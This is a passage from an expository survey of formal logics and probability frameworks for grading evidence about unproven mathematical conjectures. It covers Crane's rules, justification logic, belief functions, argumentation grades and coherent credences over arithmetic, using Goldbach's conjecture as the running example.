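Other readings are possible. Tarau (2019), in *Modality Definition Synthesis for Epistemic Intuitionistic Logic via a Theorem Prover*, wrote a program that generated small formulas and tested each as a definition of KA. It kept a formula if, under that definition, a theorem prover could prove every law on a list that should hold for knowledge and none on a list that should not. Three formulas survived: ¬¬A, the equivalent ¬A → A, and (A → e) → A, where e is a new symbol that Tarau interprets as the agent's awareness of a proof. The third formula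 also satisfies the introduction and zero rules and the simple form of the implication rule, so those rules alone cannot show that Crane meant evidence rather than awareness.

His rules resemble an older system called lax logic. Its operator, written ◯, goes back to work by Haskell Curry in 1957, and the name comes from Michael Mendler's 1993 thesis on checking hardware designs, according to *Universal Proof Theory, TACL 2022 Lecture Notes* (2023). ◯A means that A holds under some constraint. For example, a circuit might give the right output provided that its inputs stay steady for long enough. *A logic of judgmental existence and its relation to proof irrelevance* (2024) lists three axioms:

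- A → ◯A
- ◯◯A → ◯A
- (A → B) → (◯A → ◯B)

Crane's rules give the first and the last, with Prob in place of ◯. They don't include the middle one, which *Lax Modal Lambda Calculi* (2025) calls "join" and which would turn evidence that there is evidence for A into evidence for A. Crane's rules already derive Prob(Prob(A × B)) from separate evidence for A and for B, so adding join would always give Prob(A × B). Lax logic does allow evidence to be combined this way, as *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* (2026) notes. Crane therefore has to leave join out if he doesn't want separate evidence for two claims to count as evidence for both together.

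Lax logic has no zero rule, so it can represent support for false claims. For a fixed constraint c, ◯A can be defined as c → A. If c is the standard conjectures in algebraic geometry, then ◯A holds for every A proved by assuming them. Even with excluded middle, c → A does not imply A, so support remains distinct from proof. But if someone refutes c, then c → A holds for every A, which is the same outcome as dropping Crane's zero rule.

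### Two proposals for the strength of evidence

Crane's seven rules do not make any piece of evidence stronger than another. He compares this with proof, where two proofs of a theorem both establish it and neither makes it more true than the other does. He suggests two extensions and leaves both for future work.

One option is to add an ordering. For each claim A, a function would take two pieces of evidence, a and b, and return "true" if b is stronger than a and "false" otherwise. The function need not rank every pair, since it can return "false" in both directions. Keynes took a similar view of probabilities in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, where he maintained that some can be greater or less than others without being measurable, and that other pairs cannot be compared at all. However, Crane's ordering would compare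 only evidence for the same claim, so it could not express the judgement that Goldbach's conjecture has better support than the twin prime conjecture.

Crane gives no rules for the ordering, but he calls proof the strongest kind of evidence, so one would expect a rule that evidence from a proof is at least as strong as any other evidence for the same claim. Let a and b be any two pieces of evidence for A, with the ordering read as "at least as strong". By Crane's doubly negated theorem, it is impossible that no proof of A matches a. If a proof did match, a would be at least as strong as b by the expected rule. So it is impossible that a is not at least as strong as b. The ordering must return "true" or "false", so it returns "true". Since a and b were arbitrary, all evidence for A is equally strong. Having the ordering return a proposition instead would block the step from "not false" to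 "true", but excluded middle would restore it.

The other proposal needs no new rules. Applying Prob repeatedly gives a series of types:

Prob⁰(A) := A, and Probⁿ⁺¹(A) := Prob(Probⁿ(A)).

Level 0 contains proofs of A, level 1 evidence for A, level 2 evidence that there is evidence for A, and so on. Crane states a law for reasoning across levels:

Probᵐ(A) × Probⁿ(A → B) → Probᵐ⁺ⁿ(B).

If m and n are both 0, this is ordinary deduction, and if both are 1, the conclusion is at level 2. The derivation of the law uses the evidence for A → B to turn each proof of A into a member of Probⁿ(B), then applies the implication rule m times. If an argument starts from a proved claim and has ten conjectural steps, each with evidence at level 1, its conclusion is at level 10.

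The level counts uncertain steps without measuring how uncertain they are. If each of the ten steps has a credence of 0.99 given the ones before it, the probability that they all hold is about 0.90. A conclusion that depends on a single step with a credence of 0.6 is at level 1, so it appears better supported than the ten-step conclusion even though it is much less likely. Checking Goldbach's conjecture up to 200 and checking it up to 4 × 10^18 would both count as evidence at level 1.

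A high level of evidence does not mean weak support. The introduction rule turns any member of Probⁿ(A) into a member of Probⁿ⁺¹(A), so a claim with a proof has evidence at every level. For Goldbach's conjecture, G, evidence at any level yields a proof, because repeated use of Prob(A) → ¬¬A gives ¬¬G, and ¬¬G implies G.

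## Weighted reasons: justification logic, belief functions and argumentation

Crane's rules exclude misleading evidence and give no usable measure of strength. Other formal systems also represent a person's reasons as objects, but they allow those reasons to be weak, mistaken or conflicting. Justification logic labels a claim with a reason for it. The theory of belief functions distributes a fixed amount of support over sets of possibilities. Argumentation systems grade a claim by the arguments for and against it.

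### Reasons as labels

In justification logic, the formula t : A means that t is a reason for A. It looks like Crane's a : Prob(A), but t : A is a proposition, so one can negate it or put it after an "if".

Sergei Artemov designed the first such system, the Logic of Proofs, for mathematics. Its reasons are formal proofs in arithmetic, and it has the axiom t : A → A, so every claim with a reason is true. Later versions drop that axiom and admit weaker reasons, such as an observation or something that a friend of a friend has heard, as Kokkinis, Maksimović and colleagues, in *First Steps towards Probabilistic Justification Logic*, explain. Two rules remain:

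- **Application.** If u : (A → B) and v : A, then u·v : B.
- **Sum.** If u : A or v : A, then u + v : A.

Let u be the proof, by subtracting 3, that the strong Goldbach conjecture implies the weak one, and let e be Oliveira e Silva's search. If e is a reason for the strong conjecture, then u·e is a reason for the weak one. Crane's implication rule gives the same result, but here u can be any reason for the implication, not just a proof. A reason for A and a reason for B also combine into a reason for "A and B", given a reason for the tautology "if A, then if B, then A and B".

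Without the axiom t : A → A, a reason can support a false claim. The 900 million successes, x, can remain a reason for Pólya's conjecture P after Tanaka's counterexample supplies a reason r for ¬P. But "if P, then if not P, then B" is a tautology for any claim B. If d is a reason for this tautology, then (d·x)·r is a reason for B, even when B is 2 = 5. Dropping Crane's zero rule had the same effect. The label at least shows that this reason for 2 = 5 was built from both x and r, but neither rule discounts it because of this.

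### Adding numbers to reasons

Milnikel (2013), in *The Logic of Uncertain Justifications*, attaches a number to the label. His formula t :_r A means that one has confidence r that t is evidence for A. One may always lower the number, and a sum s + t keeps the confidence of either part. Application multiplies:

if s :_p (A → B) and t :_q A, then s·t :_pq B.

Suppose a mathematician has confidence 0.8 that a heuristic argument h is evidence for a conjecture A, and confidence 0.9 that a colleague's unchecked draft k is evidence that A implies B. Then k·h is evidence for B with confidence 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

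Kokkinis and colleagues show that the product rule requires the two premises to be independent. They use a set of possible worlds with a probability distribution, and take "t : A has probability at least r" to mean that t is a reason for A in worlds with a total probability of at least r. Milnikel's other axioms hold on this reading without the independence assumption. In the example, h might fail in 20% of the worlds and k in a different 10%. Both then succeed in only 70%, which is less than the 72% given by the product rule.

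The gap grows with the length of the argument. Ten premises with confidence 0.9 each give a joint confidence of about 0.35 if they are independent. Without independence, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because at least one premise could fail in every world. Independence is hard to defend when several steps rely on the same random model of the primes.

It also matters for the sum rule. If two separate reasons for a conjecture have confidence 0.6 and 0.7, Milnikel's axioms guarantee only 0.7 for their sum. On the possible-worlds reading, independent reasons both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.88.

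These numbers measure confidence in t : A, not in A. In the possible-worlds system, t can be a reason for A in 99% of the worlds while A is false in all of them. The system can therefore represent misleading evidence, but the 0.99 is not a credence in the conjecture.

*Probabilistic Justification Logic*, by Kokkinis, Ognjanović and Studer, presents a second system, which allows the number to go inside the formula. One can then write that the search is a reason to give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of at least 0.8, and that the random model of the primes is a reason to give it at least 0.99. They contrast this with a logic by Fan and Liau in which every reason for a claim has the same certainty as the best one.

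They try their system on the lottery paradox, which has the same structure as the ten claims about the distant digit of π. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. If any reason t for a probability above 0.99 can be converted into a reason pb(t) for outright belief, then joining 1,000 such reasons, one for each ticket, would give a reason to believe that no ticket wins. Kokkinis and colleagues therefore forbid joined reasons that contain two different terms of the form pb(t).

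Their restriction still allows one to calculate a joint probability first and then convert it into a belief once. The rules of the lottery are a reason to give "tickets 1 to 9 all lose" a probability of 0.991, which is high enough for belief. The probability that tickets 1 to 10 all lose is exactly 0.99, which is not high enough. The restriction therefore blocks the paradox but still allows belief in conjunctions whose joint probability is high enough.

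Anything provable in this logic has probability 1, so the logic requires omniscience about its own theorems. These include the theorems of propositional logic and of the rules for reasons and probabilities, but not those of arithmetic. One can write the claim about the digit of π as a single letter D and give it a probability of 1/10, but only because D has no internal structure in the logic.

Kokkinis and colleagues illustrate their two systems with observation, hearsay and lotteries, but do not apply either one to mathematical conjectures. The philosopher Lurie (2018) rejects Milnikel's logic and a version of Kokkinis and colleagues' logic, even as accounts of how ordinary evidence justifies belief, and proposes a different justification logic.

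A related logic, from Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer's *A logic of interactive proofs* (2021), comes closer to mathematics. It models what a verifier learns in an interactive proof, where a prover with unlimited computing power answers challenges from a verifier with much less. If the prover knows a claim for reason t, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n^k, a run of complexity n justifies the verifier in concluding that the prover knows it. If the prover lacks that reason, the probability is at most 1/n^k. Both bounds hold once n is large enough for the chosen k. With k = 2 and n = 1,000, the second bound is one in a million.

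A dishonest prover can occasionally convince the verifier of something false. But Lehnherr and colleagues keep the axiom t : A → A for both agents, so a run that fools the verifier does not count as a justification. Their logic also concerns what a prover already knows, so it is a poor fit for a claim that nobody has proved.

### Belief functions

Some reasons are too incomplete to determine a single degree of belief. A paper in *Language Logic and Computation* gives the example of a friend who has seen a forecast of rain but does not say which one. If the forecasts she might have seen give probabilities from r to s, one's degree of belief in rain lies in that interval.

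Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, also use two numbers for each claim. One starts with a set of possibilities and divides a total mass of 1 among its non-empty subsets. Mass on a subset supports the claim that the truth lies somewhere in it, without favouring any possibility in it. The belief in A, Bel(A), is the total mass on subsets where A holds in every possibility. The plausibility of A, Pl(A), is the total mass on subsets where A holds in at least one possibility, which equals 1 − Bel(not A).

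Suppose someone takes the search to support Goldbach's conjecture, G, to degree 0.8. They assign 0.8 to "G is true" and the other 0.2 to the whole set, "G is true or G is false". Then Bel(G) is 0.8, Bel(¬G) is 0 and Pl(G) is 1. An ordinary credence of 0.8 in G would require a credence of 0.2 in ¬G, although no one has found any evidence for ¬G.

For claims A and B that exclude each other, ordinary probabilities add up exactly. Belief functions satisfy only

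Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B).

For example, suppose an unchecked argument concludes that the 10^100th digit of π is even. A mathematician who trusts it to degree 0.6 assigns mass 0.6 to the set {0, 2, 4, 6, 8} and 0.4 to the set of all ten digits. Let A be the claim that the digit is 0 or 2, and B the claim that it is 4, 6 or 8. No mass lies within {0, 2} or within {4, 6, 8}, so Bel(A) and Bel(B) are both 0, but Bel(A or B) is 0.6.

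Crane compares this inequality with his law that evidence for either of two claims is evidence for "A or B". Reading his arrow as "is at most" turns the law into the inequality, and he concludes that his theory is consistent with Shafer's. But Crane's law also holds for claims that overlap, and the inequality does not. If A and B are both Goldbach's conjecture, with belief 0.8, the inequality would require 0.8 to be at least 1.6. Crane's rules also do not allow evidence for both a claim and its negation, whereas a belief function can put 0.5 on G, 0.3 on ¬G and 0.2 on the whole set.

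To combine masses from two independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the overlap of the two subsets. It then discards products whose subsets do not overlap and scales up the rest to total 1.

This rule handles refutation well. Suppose that a mathematician in 1950 assigned a mass of 0.8 to Pólya's conjecture and 0.2 to the whole set. Tanaka's counterexample assigns a mass of 1 to the conjecture's being false. The rule discards the product 0.8 × 1, because the conjecture and its negation do not overlap, and scales the remaining 0.2 up to 1. The earlier support, though genuine, was misleading, and belief in the conjecture falls from 0.8 to 0.

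The rule can also handle the two conjectures of Hardy and Littlewood that cannot both be true. Suppose two independent bodies of evidence each give a different one of the conjectures a mass of 0.9 and leave 0.1 on the whole set. The rule discards the conflicting product, 0.81, which leaves 0.09 on each conjecture and 0.01 on the whole set. Dividing by the remaining total of 0.19 gives a belief of about 0.47 in each conjecture. In Crane's system, evidence for both conjectures leads to a contradiction.

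Before 1974, nobody knew that the conjectures were incompatible, so the list of possibilities would have included "both are true". Hensley and Richards's theorem removes it. The theory assumes omniscience only about the listed possibilities, so if B holds in every listed possibility where A holds, then Bel(B) is at least Bel(A). If the list were restricted to what is logically possible, it would contain only one value for the digit of π. Dempster and Shafer worked on statistical inference and evidence in general, not on conjectures, and Crane compares the theories without applying belief functions to any particular conjecture.

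### Grading claims by the arguments for and against

Argumentation systems can grade arguments without numbers. *Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information* (Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox, 2013; first published 1993) starts from a database of premises that may contradict one another. An argument for A is a minimal set of premises from which A follows by classical logic. The argument's grade depends on which other arguments can be built from the database. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (Krause, Fox and Judson, 2013; first published 1995) adds "open" as the lowest grade.

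| Grade of A | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | A is a well-formed claim, whether or not there is any argument for it |
| Supported | there is an argument for A, perhaps from inconsistent premises |
| Plausible | there is an argument for A from consistent premises, though there may be one against it too |
| Probable | there is a consistent argument for A and none against it |
| Confirmed | in addition, there is no consistent argument against any premise of the argument for A |
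| Certain | A is a tautology, so the argument for it needs no premises |

The grade of Goldbach's conjecture depends on the premises in the database. With no premises, it is open. If we add the premises that the conjecture has passed 900 million checks and that every claim that has passed 900 million checks is true, the conjecture follows. It is then confirmed, because the database contains nothing against it or either premise.

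The second premise is false, because Pólya's conjecture passed 900 million checks but turned out to be false. Adding these two facts gives a consistent argument against the premise, so Goldbach's conjecture drops to "probable".

Gowers's altered conjecture, that powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are exceptions to Goldbach's, has passed the same checks. With this fact added, the general premise also implies the altered conjecture, and therefore that Goldbach's is false. There are now consistent arguments on both sides, so Goldbach's conjecture is only plausible.

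Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues also let users rank premises. In their example, a patient has stomach pain immediately after meals and again later, and the two symptoms point to different ulcers. The doctor ranks the immediate pain higher because it is more dominant, which favours gastric ulcer. A mathematician could likewise rank Goldbach's record above that of the altered conjecture because Goldbach's statement is more natural. Goldbach's conjecture would then be probable again, but the mathematician would have to supply the judgement about naturalness.

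The scale allows for misleading evidence and limits the effect of contradictions. The general premise and the two facts about Pólya's conjecture are inconsistent, so 2 = 5 follows from them. This makes 2 = 5 supported, but it is not plausible unless it also has a consistent argument. A claim can still be confirmed if its premises are not involved in the inconsistency.

However, the grades assume logical omniscience, because they depend on which arguments exist, not on which ones anyone has found. Suppose the database contains only the axioms of arithmetic, and these are consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is then confirmed if it has a proof, even an undiscovered one. If it has a counterexample, its negation is confirmed. If it has neither a proof nor a refutation, it is open. Nobody currently knows which of these holds. Even a proved theorem such as 2 + 2 = 4 is only confirmed, since its proof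 uses the axioms as premises.

These two papers apply their methods to empirical claims, and neither grades a mathematical conjecture. Krause and colleagues built a prototype that assesses whether a chemical is likely to cause cancer, a field in which experts often distrust precise probabilities. For aniline and guinea pigs, it found arguments on both sides and gave the verdict "equivocal", with a belief of 0.68 and a plausibility of 0.76. These belief-function values are computed from weights on the premises and represent the probability that the premises prove the claim. Krause and colleagues chose the weights only for illustration, and they left open whether people understand words such as "probable" as the scale defines them.

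One can also repair an inconsistent database instead of grading the claims in it. *Comparing Dialectical Systems* (2025) describes an agent that ranks its premises by how firmly it holds them, and removes or revises some when it meets a contradiction or a counterexample. If such an agent removed the premise that 900 million checks guarantee truth, Goldbach's conjecture would be open again. If it limited the premise to natural statements, Pólya's conjecture would still be a problem, since it is hardly less natural than Goldbach's.

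## Probabilities for unproven sentences

Belief functions and graded arguments require someone to choose a list of possibilities or premises. A broader approach gives a credence to every sentence of a formal language. The laws of probability then connect the credences of Goldbach's conjecture, each of its instances and the claim about the distant digit of π. The language of arithmetic is enough for these examples. It has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition, multiplication, exponentiation and "less than", and logical words such as "not", "and" and "for every". Its standard axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA).

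A probability function P gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent if it obeys three laws:

- P(0 = 0) = 1.
- If PA proves that A and B are equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
- If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Suppose that A implies B. Then B is equivalent to "A, or B without A", and these two alternatives exclude each other. So P(B) is P(A) plus something that cannot be negative, which means that P(B) is at least P(A). It takes two more lines to show that every theorem T has credence 1:

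0 = 0 implies T, so P(0 = 0) ≤ P(T).
P(0 = 0) = 1, so P(T) = 1.

An argument about bets leads to the same conclusion. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber called credences coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in T would be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if T is true. Since T is true in every possible state of the world, the seller always loses 10 cents.

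Garber found this demand absurd. He thought that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. He also argued that assuming logical omniscience causes trouble in empirical science. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century, and this made him more confident in the theory. But under Bayes' rule, evidence that already has a credence of 1 cannot change any other credence. According to Garber, Einstein instead learned that the theory implied the irregularity. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as the theory was written down.

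### Conjecturing above a threshold

Under the threshold account of conjecture, or Lockean thesis, one should conjecture A if P(A) ≥ t, for some fixed t such as 0.9. If P is coherent and A implies B, one should then also conjecture B, since P(B) ≥ P(A) ≥ t.

A conjunction of conjectures may not itself qualify as a conjecture. The claims that the 10^100th digit of π is not 7 and that the next digit is not 7 each have a credence of 0.9, so each qualifies. If we treat the digits as independent, the credence in both claims together is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold. With seven such claims, the credence in their conjunction is about 0.48, so at least one of them is probably false. Any threshold t between 0 and 1 has the same problem, because t × t is less than t. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, notes that this drop in credence is unwelcome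 in mathematics, where people are used to combining any number of results without losing certainty.

However, a coherent P could not give the two claims about π credences of 0.9, because it gives every decidable claim a credence of 1 or 0. Under the threshold account, we should then conjecture exactly those decidable claims that are true. This removes the problem with conjunctions, but anyone with such credences would already be certain which decidable claims are true and would not need to conjecture them.

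Just as strangely, a coherent P can give Goldbach's conjecture, G, a positive credence only if G is true. If G is false, it has a counterexample that PA can verify, so P(G) is 0. Crane's rules had nearly the same consequence, since under them any evidence for G becomes a proof of it.

### Weakening the laws

The philosopher Ian Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, considered someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The standard theory would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed instead that a logical constraint applies to people's credences only once they know about it. Until someone has a proof that A implies B, their credence in A may be higher than their credence in B. The argument about the ticket also loses its force, because a seller who does not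 know that T is a theorem cannot foresee the loss.

This view permits a credence of 1/10 that the digit is 7, but it also permits a credence of 0.97, as long as the other nine values share the remaining 0.03. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) object that relaxing the constraints gives no guidance on what credences to have before a proof is found, for instance when someone only suspects that A implies B.

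Olivier Ramaré proved in 1995 that every even number is the sum of at most six primes. Goldbach's conjecture implies this theorem, so the proof should have made the conjecture more credible. By Bayes' rule, the new credence in the conjecture is the old one divided by the credence that the theorem had before Ramaré proved it. Hacking's rule allows an old credence of 0.9 in the conjecture alongside either 0.99 or 0.92 in the theorem. The credence in the conjecture rises to about 0.91 in the first case and about 0.98 in the second.

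Garber wanted to explain how credences should change when someone discovers that A implies B. One option is to set the credence in B given A to 1 and then adjust the others until they are as coherent as possible. He rejected this because it gives too little guidance about which of the many possible adjustments to make. The other option is to use Bayes' rule, as one would for any other discovery. But that requires "A implies B" to have a credence below 1 beforehand, which is incoherent if the implication holds.

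His solution, as Nappo and colleagues describe it, is to treat "A implies B" as an atomic sentence, written as a single letter, τ. Because τ has no internal structure, the laws of probability no longer force its credence to be 1 or 0. A separate rule must then connect τ to its intended meaning, such as that B has credence 1 given A and τ.

Let A be general relativity, B the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and τ the claim that A entails B. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Einstein's credence in A is 0.3, and that his credence in τ is 0.6 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false. His overall credence in τ is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.32. When he derives B from A, he learns that τ is true, and his credence in A rises to 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56.

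This works less well in pure mathematics. If B is already a theorem, every statement implies it given the axioms, so learning that a new conjecture implies B adds no information. Mathematicians are impressed when the conjecture leads to B by an unexpected route, and τ would have to express that instead.

The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that Garber's solution is also incomplete, because it still requires credence 1 in every tautology (a sentence that is true because of how it uses words like "and", "or" and "not"). Some tautologies are very hard to recognise. A truth table for a sentence with 300 sentence letters has 2^300 rows, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

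In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed a more selective approach that applies the laws of probability only to a limited set of sentences that a realistic person can handle, for example because the deductions between them are short. Within this set, his notion of "local provability" is not transitive. A may locally imply B, and B may locally imply C, without A locally implying C, because the combined proof may be too long. People can then be uncertain about a complicated tautology, or about the 10^100th digit of π, if the calculation exceeds their resources.

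The philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected that Gaifman's account is too strict about proofs within those resources. It requires a mathematician who has written a proof and understands every step to be certain of the result, but some doubt sometimes seems rational. If a proof has 100 steps and she has an independent 0.1% chance of having misjudged each one, the chance that she has made no mistake is only about 90%. Gaifman's limits also settle only where the laws apply, so like Hacking's rule, they leave open which credence to give the digit.

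### Scoring credences by their results

MacFie's approach does address the choice between 1/10 and some other number. He treats a credence as a fair betting price, so someone with a credence of 0.1 would consider 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. He asks which prices would best serve a bettor with limited computing power, without assuming that the prices obey the laws of probability.

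He argues that one cannot answer this for a single claim. The best credence is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and a very short program can print the right number, even if nobody knows which one. So he evaluates methods that assign credences to a whole class of claims.

One way to rate a method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Suppose that somebody picks n at random from a vast range and asks whether the nth digit of π is 7, and that a tenth of the digits in that range are 7s. Someone who always answers 1/10 has an average score of

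0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Always answering 1/1000 gives a score of about 0.0998, and always answering 1/2 gives 0.25. The score provides a precise sense in which 1/10 is a better credence than 1/1000. Computing every digit would give a perfect score of 0, so MacFie compares only methods that stay within a fixed limit on computation. If the limit increases, a different method may become the best one, and it may assign different credences. In his theory, extra computing power can therefore change credences, as new information does in ordinary probability theory.

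The average score depends on how one picks the questions. MacFie considers judging methods by their worst case instead, but then the best method is to answer 1/2 every time, unless some method within the limit can solve the problem exactly.

This approach works much less well for Goldbach's conjecture. MacFie considers only decidable claims, because a bet on a claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute would never pay out. It is also unclear whether to class the conjecture with claims about whole numbers that have passed 10^18 checks or with claims that a random model of the primes predicts, and the proportion of true claims could be quite different in the two classes.

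MacFie applies the same criticism to a claim that Kurt Gödel considered in 1951, that for every n, the digits of π between the nth and the n²th are not all zeros. Gödel thought the claim's probability approaches 1 as it is verified for larger n. The logician George Boolos later wondered whether it makes sense to ask at which n the probability would exceed 0.999. On MacFie's account, there is no definite answer for this one claim, because it may have neither a proof nor a refutation, and if it has either, a method could simply include the right answer.

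In 1993, Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 showing that Goldbach's conjecture has a probability above 0.99999. MacFie sees a similar difficulty with this idea. Such a result would probably be useful only if different mathematicians had to agree on the probability, and MacFie expects some subjectivity to remain.

### Credences from a prover and a set of examples

*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) constructs credences from two programs with limited resources: a prover that looks for refutations and a model checker that tests whether a sentence holds in a particular structure. In a theory about magmas, for instance, the structures would be the magmas that a mathematician happens to know.

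If the prover refutes a sentence, Huang gives it a belief of 0. Otherwise, the belief is

1 − (number of known examples in which the checker finds the sentence false) / (M + α),

where M is the number of known examples and α is a positive constant. Suppose a mathematician knows nine magmas and sets α to 1. If the commutative law fails in three of them, it has a belief of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If it fails in all nine, its belief is 0.1. The constant prevents the belief from reaching 0 when there is no refutation.

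These beliefs are not probabilities, because a sentence and its negation both have a belief of 1 if the checker has found neither false in any example. To obtain probabilities, Huang arranges descriptions of possible structures in a tree. Each description specifies which kinds of individuals exist and how they are related, in more detail further down the tree. Huang divides each description's probability among those directly below it in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose a description has a probability of 0.5 and the three below it have beliefs of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. They receive probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the prover then refutes the third, the first two receive 0.25 each.

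The result is a probability distribution over the paths through the tree, but it does not require logical omniscience. Descriptions with hidden contradictions keep a positive probability until the prover finds the contradictions, so equivalent sentences can have different probabilities.

Huang's method answers the question that Hacking left open, but the answer depends heavily on which examples a person knows. The method is also of little use for Goldbach's conjecture. The relevant example is the set of natural numbers, and the checker would have to test every even number to find that the conjecture holds there. An unfinished search that has found no counterexample, such as Oliveira e Silva's computations, does not change the belief in the conjecture or in its negation.

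### The Gaifman condition

None of the proposals so far says how the credence in a general claim should relate to the credences in its instances. Gaifman suggested a natural rule in 1964, now called the Gaifman condition. The probability of a universal claim is the limit of the probabilities of its finite conjunctions of instances:

P(B(n) for every n) = the limit of P(B(0) and B(1) and … and B(n)) as n grows.

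For Goldbach's conjecture, with S(n) as the claim that n is the sum of two primes, this becomes

P(G) = the limit of P(S(4) and S(6) and … and S(2n)) as n grows.

Suppose a mathematician who is not omniscient has a credence of 0.99 in G. Under the Gaifman condition, her credence that every even number up to N passes must approach 0.99 as N grows. So for some N, her credence that there is a counterexample up to N is at least 0.0099. Almost all her doubt about the conjecture must therefore concern counterexamples up to that N, which may be far too large for any search to reach.

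If her credences are also coherent, the condition requires P(G) to be 1 if G is true and 0 if it is false. If G is true, PA can prove each of the finite conjunctions, so they all have probability 1, and the limit of their probabilities is also 1. If G is false, the conjunctions have probability 0 from the first counterexample onwards, so the limit is 0.

Coherence alone requires less than the Gaifman condition. G, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could be true but unprovable in PA. In that case, PA also has models in which G is false. Besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, these models contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and the counterexamples to G are among the extras. A coherent P can give such models some weight and so have a credence below 1 in G, which the Gaifman condition does not allow.

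### What a computer can calculate

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive logic whose language is rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities are accessible enough for a machine to learn with. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two conditions conflict once the language includes arithmetic. The paper distinguishes several degrees of accessibility, three of which matter most here.

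- **Computable.** A program can calculate P(A) to any accuracy one asks for.
- **Limit-computable.** A program produces a series of guesses that converges to P(A), but it may never be possible to tell how close the latest guess is.
- **Arithmetically definable.** A formula in the language of arithmetic specifies the value of P(A) to any accuracy, even if no program can find it.

Every computable function is limit-computable, and every limit-computable function is arithmetically definable.

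Mercier and colleagues begin with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It adds symbols for empirical properties to the language of arithmetic, but interprets the arithmetical part in the ordinary natural numbers. Sentences true in every such model have probability 1, the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up, and the Gaifman condition holds. No arithmetically definable function P meets these requirements, because P would give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. A formula that defined P would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

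Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem. They called a probability function definable if one could define its values on simple quantifier-free empirical sentences, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, because the definition then covers hardly any of the sentences the richer language can express.

Dropping the Gaifman condition does not solve the problem if every model has the same domain and the language has a name for each member of that domain, as with the natural numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition then follows from the other two requirements.

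Mercier and colleagues prove that if P satisfies the Gaifman condition, it must still give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, even when every model of PA is allowed, including those with extra numbers. The argument for Goldbach's conjecture extends to sentences with more quantifiers. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every N there is a pair of twin primes above N. If there is such a pair for a given N, PA can prove it, so that instance has probability 1. If there is none, PA can rule out any finite number of candidates, so the instance has probability 0 by the Gaifman condition. Applying the condition again to all values of N gives the conjecture probability 1 or 0. P is again not arithmetically definable, by Tarski's theorem.

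Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the fixed domain and the Gaifman condition, and replace truth in models with provability. The two remaining requirements are that anything PA proves has probability 1, and that if PA proves two sentences are not both true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. These are equivalent to the three laws of coherence at the start of this section. Some limit-computable functions satisfy them, but no computable function does.

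| Requirements on P | Most accessible P |
|---|---|
| Truths in all models on the natural numbers have probability 1; probabilities add up | not even arithmetically definable |
| Theorems of PA have probability 1; probabilities add up; the Gaifman condition holds | not even arithmetically definable |
| Theorems of PA have probability 1; probabilities add up | limit-computable, but never computable |

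To construct a limit-computable function, one starts with the theorems of PA and goes through a list of all sentences in order. One adds each sentence unless the theorems and the sentences already added refute it, in which case one adds its negation. The result is a consistent theory that settles every sentence. Giving probability 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to the rest satisfies both requirements.

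A function with only these two values is of little use, because no evidence can change it. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several such theories, starting from different assumptions about the empirical properties, and take a weighted average. The same method can give some unproven sentences of arithmetic intermediate values. If PA neither proves nor refutes Goldbach's conjecture, one can build one theory that includes it and another that includes its negation, and weight them 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the conjecture a credence of 0.9. If PA does settle the conjecture, no coherent P can give it an intermediate credence. A credence of 0.9 therefore requires that PA cannot settle the conjecture, but mathematicians who say they are 90% sure of it do not mean this.

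The proof that no computable function can serve as P goes the other way and builds a theory from the probabilities. Suppose a program could calculate P to any accuracy. It could go through the list of sentences again and choose either each sentence or its negation, so that the choice has positive probability together with all the earlier ones. At least one of the two must qualify, and the program will eventually find one that does by calculating P more and more accurately. The chosen sentences form a consistent theory that includes every theorem of PA and settles every sentence. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out a program that lists such a theory.

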